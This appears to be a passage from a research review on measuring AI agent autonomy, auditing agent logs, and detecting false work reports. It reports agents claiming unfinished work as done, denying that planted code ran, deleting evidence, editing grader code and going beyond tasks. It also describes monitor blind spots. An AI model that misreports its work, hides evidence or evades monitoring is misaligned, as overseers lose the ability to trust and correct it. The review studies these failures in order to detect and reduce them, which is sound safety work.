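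Claude also rated each call for autonomy from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). System health checks that ran on a heartbeat had one of the highest averages, 8.0, possibly because no person was present when they ran. But if the agents were working through a fixed checklist, as instructed in OpenClaw's default heartbeat prompt, someone else had chosen the time, the goal and most of the steps. Separate ratings for the five parts would have shown this.

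### Scoring autonomy from code

Some of these questions have answers before an agent runs. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, by reading their code. They gave each application a lower, middle or higher score on five attributes. The last column shows how well three raters agreed:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Agreement (kappa) |
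|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Interactions with no set limit | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

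Human involvement in AutoGen depends partly on each agent's `human_input_mode` parameter, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score for human involvement. The setting can still be misleading, because an agent that talks to the user may direct several others that never do. The user is then formally involved but sees little of the work.

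The raters agreed fairly well overall (kappa 0.64), but poorly on what actions an agent could take. Developers often add their own tools or a second framework, so a reviewer of the AutoGen code may miss some of an agent's abilities. The code also shows only what an agent is allowed to do. An agent allowed to run indefinitely might still finish in ten seconds or ask for help at every step.

Three of the five attributes bear on risk more than on independence. Actions and environment determine how much damage an agent could do, and observability determines whether anyone could find out. An unsupervised agent that can only use a calculator may act more independently than a powerful one that asks permission for everything. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and treats the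 range of things it can do as a separate matter.

Their five levels describe the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only for permission or when it can't continue.
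5. Observer: the user can watch the agent or switch it off, but can't direct it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose finding an agent's level with a test in which a user stands by to help. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is at level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise, the user becomes a little more involved in each round until the agent succeeds, and records the help given.

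This test would capture interactions that code inspection misses, but it partly measures ability, which the definition was supposed to exclude. An agent might reach level 5 on easy tasks and only level 3 on hard ones without a change to its design. An agent built never to consult anyone could fail the first round, and later rounds would not help if it had no way to receive advice. A simpler approach would be to record how often the agent consults a person and what it leaves to them, and to report its success rate separately.

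The levels don't cover who started the activity or chose the goal, because the framework assumes a user makes the initial request. It therefore leaves out an agent that acts on a timer and picks its own subject.

### Agents with no assigned task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested agents that had to choose their own goals. Six models each completed three runs of ten cycles. The agents could store memories and write to a human operator, but had no assigned task. Their behavior fell into three patterns:

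| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a project, such as an algorithm based on ant colonies | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Running experiments on themselves | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophizing about their own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

The scaffold contributed to every part of the behavior that Szeider calls spontaneous. The software started each cycle and ended the run after ten cycles. It returned each cycle's output to the model as input for the next, using a template that asked for reflection and a plan, so a project could continue without the model having to choose it again. The system prompt described "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and told the model that it must choose what to explore, without mentioning the option of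 doing nothing. It also described the agent's cycles and memory in some detail, which may have made the agent's own situation an obvious subject.

The operator also influenced some runs. In one, the operator told a Gemini agent that the purpose was to observe "what emerges" when an agent has freedom, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. In an Opus run, the agent used game theory to ask about its interaction with the operator, who replied that the game was not infinite "since I'm mortal". The agent then argued that being finite gives things meaning.

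Sonnet, Opus and Gemini wrote to the operator most often, averaging 5.3 to 8.3 messages per run. In all nine of their runs, the agent turned to examining its own nature. The operator's answers may have encouraged this, or agents that were already examining themselves may have had more questions to ask.

The choice of model still made a clear difference. All six models received the same system prompt, yet GPT-5 and o3 always produced projects and Opus always philosophized, so the scaffold alone can't explain the contrast. However, Szeider ran each model only three times and used settings that made the output nearly deterministic, which makes similar runs less surprising. The settings did not guarantee similar runs, since Grok's three runs followed three different patterns.

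These runs also provide some evidence on whether goals recur, because the agents had no earlier memories to draw on. They support a general tendency to start projects, but not a particular recurring goal. One GPT-5 agent designed and refined artifacts, while another built a system for managing knowledge.

Szeider reports no runs with a different system prompt. Such runs would be the most useful next experiment. One version could replace "continuous exploration" with a neutral description and allow the agent to stop. Others could remove the operator, the memory or the reflection template, one at a time. If Opus philosophized under all of these conditions, the tendency would come largely from the model. If it stopped philosophizing when the prompt no longer described its cycles and memory, much of the tendency would come from the scaffold.

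### Human guidance in a scientific discovery

The same questions arise when a company credits its agents with a discovery. Suppose a company announces that its agents searched DNA databases for a day and found a new family of enzymes. A university team replies that it had already found the same family but not published it, and suspects that people guided the search more than the company admits.

The length of the search shows at most how long the agents ran. An auditor would need the original prompts and any files supplied with them to find out who set the goal. The auditor would also need earlier drafts and records of failed runs, since people may have narrowed the search before the final run began. Messages sent during the search would show whether anyone redirected it. The agents' tool calls would show when the enzymes first appeared and could help show whether an agent or a person singled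 them out from the other results.

Whether the university team's work reached the agents is a separate question. If the team had discussed its results with the company's model, training-data records could show whether the company later trained on those conversations, and access logs could show whether its staff had read them. Even if neither had happened, the prompts would still need checking, because someone who learned of similar work another way could have used them to point the agents toward it.

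## What a log can and cannot prove

The earlier sections mostly use logs to correct what agents write. Logs are the better evidence because the agents do not write them.

A log contains only the agent's requests and whatever came back. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators need logs because a final score does not show how an agent reached it, but that logs alone are not sufficient. Some events on a computer leave no clear trace in the log, the report or the finished files.

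### Code that ran during an ordinary task

In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a simple data-processing task in a folder that contained a planted file. Routine work in the folder could make the file's code run without the agent asking for it. The code only wrote a harmless marker file to disk. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file that appeared, changed or disappeared, and the researchers matched these changes to the times of the agent's commands.

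The code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. The final reports from those 62 trials were:

| Final report | Trials |
|---|---|
| Did not mention the security problem | 49 |
| Mentioned it without denying that the code had run | 10 |
| Mentioned it but denied that the code had run | 3 |

In the three trials with denials, the file history showed 2, 6 and 19 runs. The 49 silent reports are omissions rather than false statements, and the user had asked only for data processing. Still, in 46 of the 62 trials the agent wrote about the risk at some point, and in 28 it correctly identified how the file's code could run.

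The finished workspace also did not reliably show whether the code had run. Agents had deleted the marker in six of the 62 trials and overwritten it in four. In another trial the code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report in the marker's location, so a quick inspection would have suggested that the code had run.

The log contained the agents' commands, but a reader could easily have missed what those commands did. In one version of the test, the planted file's code ran in 39 of 45 trials, but the agents' own code referred to the file by name in only 8.

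### Calls and their effects

A log entry for a command shows that the agent requested it. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes software that combines an agent's log with separate observations of the programs, files and network connections on the same machine. The paper keeps the two kinds of evidence apart because a logged command does not prove that its program started. A program that did start may also have opened files or contacted servers that no tool call mentions. If a tool runs on another company's server, local records show the request and the reply but not what happened in between.

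Outside monitors can also produce incomplete records. The basic monitor in ExecWeave checks the machine at intervals, so it can miss short events. When it checked every 20 milliseconds, it detected 18 of 30 programs that lasted about 16 milliseconds, and when it checked every half second, it detected none. If the monitor misses a program while a similar one is running, the software may wrongly connect the agent's command to the similar program, because it is the only candidate left. Monitoring also added 62% to 409% to the running time of three test workloads, which is a large slowdown for routine use.

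### Outcome claims and the checks behind them

To support an agent's claim about an outcome, a log must show that the agent checked the outcome as well as took the action. Sometimes the log contains no check, as in the session where an agent reported that the tests passed after only searching the test files. Perhaps more often, the agent runs a check that does not cover the claim.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 395 claims that agents made in the SWE-chat sessions and admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, in some cases even though the agent had made real edits and the tests had passed. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a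 different repository from the one the user's pull request tracked. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check result was for the previous version. A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

An auditor has to ask whether the check tested the right version, in the right place and under the conditions the claim covers. The check may also be faulty. Kirgis and colleagues read logs from a widely used test of airline customer-service agents and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. They also cite cases of agents editing the code meant to grade them.

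Some effects don't need their own check. In one session, an agent reported that installing some software packages had created a file listing their exact versions. No command confirmed that the file existed, but it had been absent before, the installation had succeeded in the same folder, and such installations normally create it. Yang, He and colleagues accepted the claim, which seems right for a routine effect where a mistake would be easy to correct, but a claim that a security fix is live should be checked directly.

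The records could not settle the other 56 claims, even though the agents had admitted a problem. An admission is weak evidence, since a model may give in to a mistaken user. The researchers distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records. If the log shows no test run, the claim "the bug is fixed" is unsupported but may still be true.

### Claims that nothing changed

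Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked claims such as "I did not modify the config" by looking for logged calls that touched the named file. This works for editing tools, because their calls specify the file to change. But one command can start a script that rewrites hundreds of files, and the log may not name any of them.

For this reason, the research assistant described in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which runs on the user's own computer, treats commands as opaque. It compares the working folder before and after each command to find out what changed. It does not accept a matching size and modification time as proof that a file is unchanged.

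Comparing a folder's contents before and after a command can miss a change that the command made and then reversed, or a change outside the folder. Continuous monitoring would catch the reversed change if it covered the right location. Proving that a file had the same contents at the start and end of a session is therefore much easier than proving that the agent never touched it. If the contents did change, the auditor still has to rule out the user and other programs as the cause.

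### Reading, delegated work and missing text

A log entry showing that an agent opened a file does not prove that the agent read it. A detailed log can show which lines reached the model, as in OverclaimBench, but not how the model interpreted them. In the planted-file study, before the file's code had run, agents displayed the file's contents in 80 of the 90 trials, but they wrote in only 29 that they recognized how the code could run. The code still ran in 10 of those 29.

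Some agents may have recognized the danger without writing about it, because models differ in how much of their reasoning they expose. GPT-6 Astra never triggered the code in its six trials and wrote nothing about the risk. It always ran its programs from outside the folder, which could have been a deliberate precaution or a habit.

It is even harder to tell whether a file influenced the work. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested malicious versions of the files that give coding agents standing instructions. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages, while agents running Qwen and DeepSeek models rarely did. Agents wrote insecure code whether or not they flagged the file, so neither flagging nor silence showed whether the file had shaped the code. The file's overall effect was small and inconsistent, and the researchers could measure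 it only by comparing sessions with and without the malicious file.

When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the main agent's log may contain only the assignment it gave and the short summary it received. The subagent may have run tests that are recorded elsewhere. A missing call is therefore good evidence that the call was never made only if the auditor has the records of every agent involved. The computer's own records may not supply the missing information, because a subagent can share a process (a running program) with its parent, as Wong and Chen point out.

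Some datasets have the opposite problem, because they keep the agent's actions and drop its words. Researchers can use them to study what agents did, but not whether the agents described it accurately. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rejected GUI-Odyssey for this reason, and they say much of the public data on agents has the same limitation.

### Whether the log is intact

All these uses of a log depend on nobody having tampered with it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. When METR compiled the list, it found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. It concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

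However, the list can't show that such erasure is rare, because an agent that succeeded at it would be less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. METR and Redwood Research later found false tool-call outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

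A record is more trustworthy if the agent can't write to it. The file history in the planted-file study survived the agents' deletions because the monitor ran outside their environment.

### From a false report to an intention to mislead

Even a complete and intact log leaves open why a report is false. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, points out that a record of tool calls does not show whether a call was necessary, justified or consistent with the user's goal. The same applies to reports. Each stronger description of a false report requires more evidence:

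| Description | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate | A reliable record that conflicts with the claim |
| Contradicted by information the agent had | The same conflict, in the input the model had when it wrote the report |
| Knowingly false | Signs that the model treated the claim as false |
| Meant to mislead | Signs that the agent made the claim in order to give the reader a false belief |

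If an agent in the planted-file study reports that the file's code never ran, but the file history shows 19 runs, the report is inaccurate whether or not the agent knew about them.

To show that the agent had information contradicting its report, an auditor needs the model's input at the time of the report. The full log is not enough, because an earlier command may have displayed the marker file, but the scaffold may since have cleared that result, or only a subagent may have seen it. If the result was still in the input, the report meets the definition of an overclaim that Smyth and colleagues use. If the agent never looked for the marker, it may have had no evidence that the code had run. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases by counting the runs in the file history.

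*Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. It accepts several kinds of evidence of belief, including clear information in the model's input, such as a tool result, and the results of neutral elicitation. Using input information as evidence is practical for building a lie detector, but it almost equates "knowingly false" with "contradicted by information the agent had", even though a model can fail to use information in its input.

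An investigator can get better evidence by copying the session as it stood just before the report and asking the model many times, in neutral terms, whether the code had run. If it consistently answers yes, it is unlikely to have denied this in the report because it misunderstood the evidence. The question might still draw the model's attention to evidence it had not used while writing the report. Notes written before the report avoid this problem. For example, the agent that gave a user a specific drug dose had already recorded that it found none.

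A model can also write something it treats as false without trying to deceive anyone. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, uses test cases such as sarcasm, a game of "Wrong Answers Only" and translating someone else's deceptive text. Such cases are unlikely to explain a false statement in a report to a user about finished work. A more likely explanation is that training rewarded reports that sounded successful, and the model learned to write them without intending any effect on the reader.

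Investigators could test for an intention to mislead by rerunning the session and changing only whether the agent is told that the user will see the file history. If the agent admitted the runs when the user could check and denied them otherwise, that would be much better evidence of such an intention than a denial in both cases. The low rate of false success claims in Advani's telecom tasks, where the customer could check the result, suggests such a pattern but may have other causes.

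An agent's other actions can also help show whether it meant to deceive. The examples of deceptive behavior in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) include discouraging investigation, erasing evidence and choosing methods that reduce the risk of getting caught. But an act that removes evidence may have an innocent purpose. In the planted-file study, one GPT-5.6 Luna agent overwrote the marker with a summary of its task, but it may only have put its output in the wrong place. It would be more suspicious if an agent identified the marker as evidence that the code had run, deleted it and then denied the runs.

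METR judged that 25 of its 44 incidents involved both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Some of these judgments are weaker than others because many of the public accounts contained little information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the same models in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. To investigate more thoroughly, developers could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changes.

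## Detecting and reducing false reports

False reports are common in ordinary coding work. Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 reports from the SWE-chat sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). In a separate set of 286 cases, a user had noticed and challenged such a claim. Sorting out the problem took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, and a tenth of the cases took more than half an hour.

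### Graphs that link claims to evidence

A log lists events in order, but a reader usually starts from a claim and wants to know what supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe software that turns a session's transcript into a graph for this purpose. It runs alongside an unmodified agent, which in the prototype is Codex. The graph has three layers:

- Trace records are individual messages, tool calls and results, which the software copies from the transcript using fixed rules.
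- Evidence nodes group these records into units, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots have their own nodes.
- Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate and claim.

Each arrow between nodes has one of six labels: "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked_by" or "supports". In one demonstration, an agent analyzed air-quality data and reported how pollution varied over the day. A reader can trace that claim back to a table and a plot, then to the script that produced them. The graph also shows that the script failed on its first run and how the agent repaired it.

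Suppose an agent only searches the test files for a phrase, then claims that all tests pass. The graph should contain the claim and the search, but no test run, and so no "supports" arrow from a test run to the claim. The reader would have to notice the missing arrow, because highlighting unsupported claims is still future work.

The main weakness is that a language model groups the records and draws the arrows. If it mistook the search for a test run, it could add a "supports" arrow and make the false claim look verified. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records available. They demonstrated it on two sessions, but neither demonstration exposed a false claim. They did not measure the graph's accuracy or test it with readers.

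There is better evidence that a model can match claims to a log. Yang, He and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build FaithDetector, which lists the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the earlier transcript and quotes the evidence for its verdict. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claim the researchers had already found, such as crediting work to the wrong version of a file. They tested it on 2,356 claims, of which the published rates imply that about a fifth were unfaithful:

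| | FaithDetector | GPT-6 Astra with a one-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which the simpler method missed.

These results are much better than those of the lenient judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. But one author labeled the claims, another checked the labels, and the same team wrote the detector's instructions. Some of the detector's advantage may come from instructions that reflect the team's view of what counts as unfaithful. The test also left out claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records.

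### Receipts and required evidence

LEDGER and FaithDetector use the transcript to infer links between claims and evidence. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), which examines forensic work on agent logs, recommends leaving a link unresolved if the software did not record it during the run, even when the source seems plausible. Several systems therefore create the link as the agent works.

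*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a scaffold that issues a receipt for every tool call. If an agent searches a user's email for messages from Alice, the receipt records the tool, the number of results and a few facts, such as the senders' names. The scaffold signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. The model must label each claim in its answer as a tool result, an inference or another type, and cite a receipt. If the answer mentions five emails but the receipt records three, the software flags the claim. A claim such as "Alice seems worried" can pass only if the model labels it an inference.

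In a test of 1,800 scenarios, the software caught 91% of false claims and raised false alarms in 4% of clean scenarios. Basu created the false claims by altering correct answers, so real errors may be harder to catch. Models also left out the required labels in roughly 8–15% of responses. A receipt works best for counts, names and dates, and has no obvious field for a claim such as "the bug is fixed".

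In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tie each receipt to the exact words of the claim, the passage it cites, the version of the source and the agent's preceding steps. Their software rejected all 144 receipts they had tampered with, but it accepted all 16 claims they had written to fool its basic test of support. A claim can pass that test if half of its words appear in the cited passage, so "all 40 tests failed" counts as support for "all 40 tests passed". In a separate evaluation, a stricter test that looks for conflicts still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims. A valid receipt can therefore show where the cited evidence came from without showing that it supports the claim.

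A simpler method is to make the agent state its evidence. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, and compared three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | False claims of success | Invented details |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% |
| Also avoid unsupported claims and disclose limitations | 9.3% | 14.3% |
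| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The four fields give the agent a place to report a failure, which may explain much of the improvement. With the basic instructions, the first three models tested falsely claimed success in 85% of tasks that demanded a choice between fixed options, but almost never did so in neutral tasks. Guo and colleagues also found fewer unreported failures when they stopped requiring a fixed answer format.

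However, every task had failed, so a model that always admitted failure would have scored perfectly. Zhu and colleagues note that they would need tasks with working tools to test whether the fields make agents deny real successes. The failure was also visible in the model's input, unlike the unread files in OverclaimBench. An agent that stops halfway through a folder might write "none" in the "limitation" field.

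### Detecting false reports from activations

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of a false report in the model's activations. It defines a report as false if the final report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the transcript does not support that conclusion. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. An agent that uses a substitute source can still report honestly by saying so.

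The researchers ran three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on the impossible tasks from Guo and colleagues and on similar tasks that the models could complete. After excluding unclear or incomplete runs, they had 3,210:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Completed the task and reported success | 1,431 |
| Failed and said so | 839 |
| Failed and claimed success | 940 |

They found no run in which an agent completed the task but reported failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, found a similar imbalance. All nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. This imbalance is evidence that false reports are not random mistakes, and it suggests that reviewers with little time should check claims of completion first.

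MCAIR detects false reports with a linear probe, like the probes that predict tool calls. The probe combines activations from the first step, the last two or three steps before the report, and the step that produces the report. It caught 83–88% of false reports, and 73–78% of its flags were correct. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, compared with at most 0.84 for two language-model judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Both judges are much older than the model behind FaithDetector, so the comparison does not show that a probe would beat a current judge.

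The AUROC also gives the probe credit for an easier task. All the false reports came from impossible tasks, so a probe that detected only whether the task had failed would rank every false report above every success. It would have to guess between false reports and honest admissions of failure:

AUROC = (1,431 × 1 + 839 × 0.5) / 2,270 = 0.82

MCAIR did better than this, so it must also have detected some difference between false reports and honest admissions. But if the test data had the same mix of outcomes as the full dataset, MCAIR's AUROC on failed tasks alone could have been as low as 0.75 for Qwen3-8B.

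Another result from the study suggests that the main difficulty for a judge is establishing whether the agent did the work, rather than recognizing a claim of success. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini that the tasks were impossible, gave it detailed rules and showed it only the task materials and final reports. The model agreed with the human labels on 96.6% of 584 reports.

The probes transferred unevenly to new tasks. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained without PDF tasks reached an AUROC of 0.90 on them, but 0.50 on web-research tasks, no better than guessing. Adding eight labeled examples for each combination of prompt and outcome raised the web-research AUROC to 0.86. A developer would therefore need to test the probe on each new kind of work, and probably label more runs. Each model also needs its own probe, which requires access to the model's activations.

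MCAIR can also intervene. When the probe's estimated risk exceeds 0.5, the software tells the agent to check whether it obtained the required evidence and to disclose any failure or substitution. It does this during the task and again before the user sees the report. Across two models and three prompts, the average rate of false reports fell from 57% to 16%. (The abstract's "40.6%" reduction is the difference in percentage points.)

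The warnings did not always work. One agent had to download a document about the Human Genome Project, but saved a different document under the requested filename. Although the probe repeatedly signaled high risk, the agent still reported that it had written the research note successfully.

Xu, Song and colleagues tested the intervention only on impossible tasks, so its effect on accurate claims of success is unknown. They also did not compare it with giving the same instructions in every run, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the probe and how much from asking the agent to check its work.

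### Interfaces for human reviewers

A detector's warning still has to help someone decide whether to accept the work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent whose interface shows its steps as text and screenshots. In an early session, a participant read in the text that a shopping cart contained three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

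The researchers then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It marks each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and links it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve people used both versions to judge answers to web questions, half of which were wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages and averages:

| | Original interface | New interface |
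|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new interface, but participants did not catch more wrong answers, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. The study was small, and the 95% confidence interval for this last effect runs from almost no increase to a very large one.

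One likely cause is that the marks reflected the agent's own reasoning, so the interface displayed a green check mark when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. Participants also accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In an earlier comparison of designs, participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a list of requirements, although the comparison did not use a balanced set of tasks.

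These participants were looking for wrong answers, not false reports of work. An interface could make some false reports easier to catch by basing its marks on the log, for example by listing the files that an agent never opened. This would help only if reviewers looked at the marks, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. A short warning beside a doubtful claim may therefore be more useful to such reviewers than a complete graph.

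### Training agents to report honestly

OpenAI had already rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks when it released the GPT-5.6 models, which still misled readers in most of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Combining the counts that Smyth and colleagues give for each model shows how they differed from the other models:

| Report on an incomplete review | Three GPT-5.6 models | Nine other models |
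|---|---|---|
| Claimed a full review | 48% | 55% |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 45% | 21% |
| Admitted the gap | 6% | 25% |

The comparison shows that whatever honesty training GPT-5.6 received was not enough to make it disclose unread files. It does not show that the training failed. GPT-5.6 might have misled readers more often without it, and the other companies may have used similar methods. The tasks also differed. In the impossible tasks, a model had a failure to admit, whereas the file reviews were possible and the agents stopped early.

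The GPT-5.6 models made slightly fewer explicit false claims than the others but left many more gaps undisclosed. Training that penalized false statements without rewarding disclosure could produce this pattern. But the models differ in many other ways, and the pattern was even stronger in Grok-4.6.

A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, rewarding only one for honest reports, and compare them on impossible tasks and long reviews. Companies already track false reports in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. It would be more informative to compare rates for the same model before and after honesty training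 than to compare model generations.

Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing agents' reports with the full transcript to check whether training has made the reports more accurate. The same comparison could supply a training reward. Developers could score the report separately from the task, so that a false report is not rewarded along with good work. The report would lose points for claims the transcript contradicts and for gaps the agent does not disclose, whether or not the agent completed the task. An agent that read only 74 of the 240 files it was asked to review, and said so, would then lose points for the review but not for the report.

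The grader's mistakes would matter more in training than in occasional checks, because the model could learn to make the false claims that the grader misses. FaithDetector missed 13% of unfaithful claims even though no agent had trained against it. Yang, He and colleagues cite a related case in which a model trained to predict the results of tool calls learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate. Developers could watch for this by testing the finished model with a second checker, or a set of human-reviewed transcripts, that was not used in training.
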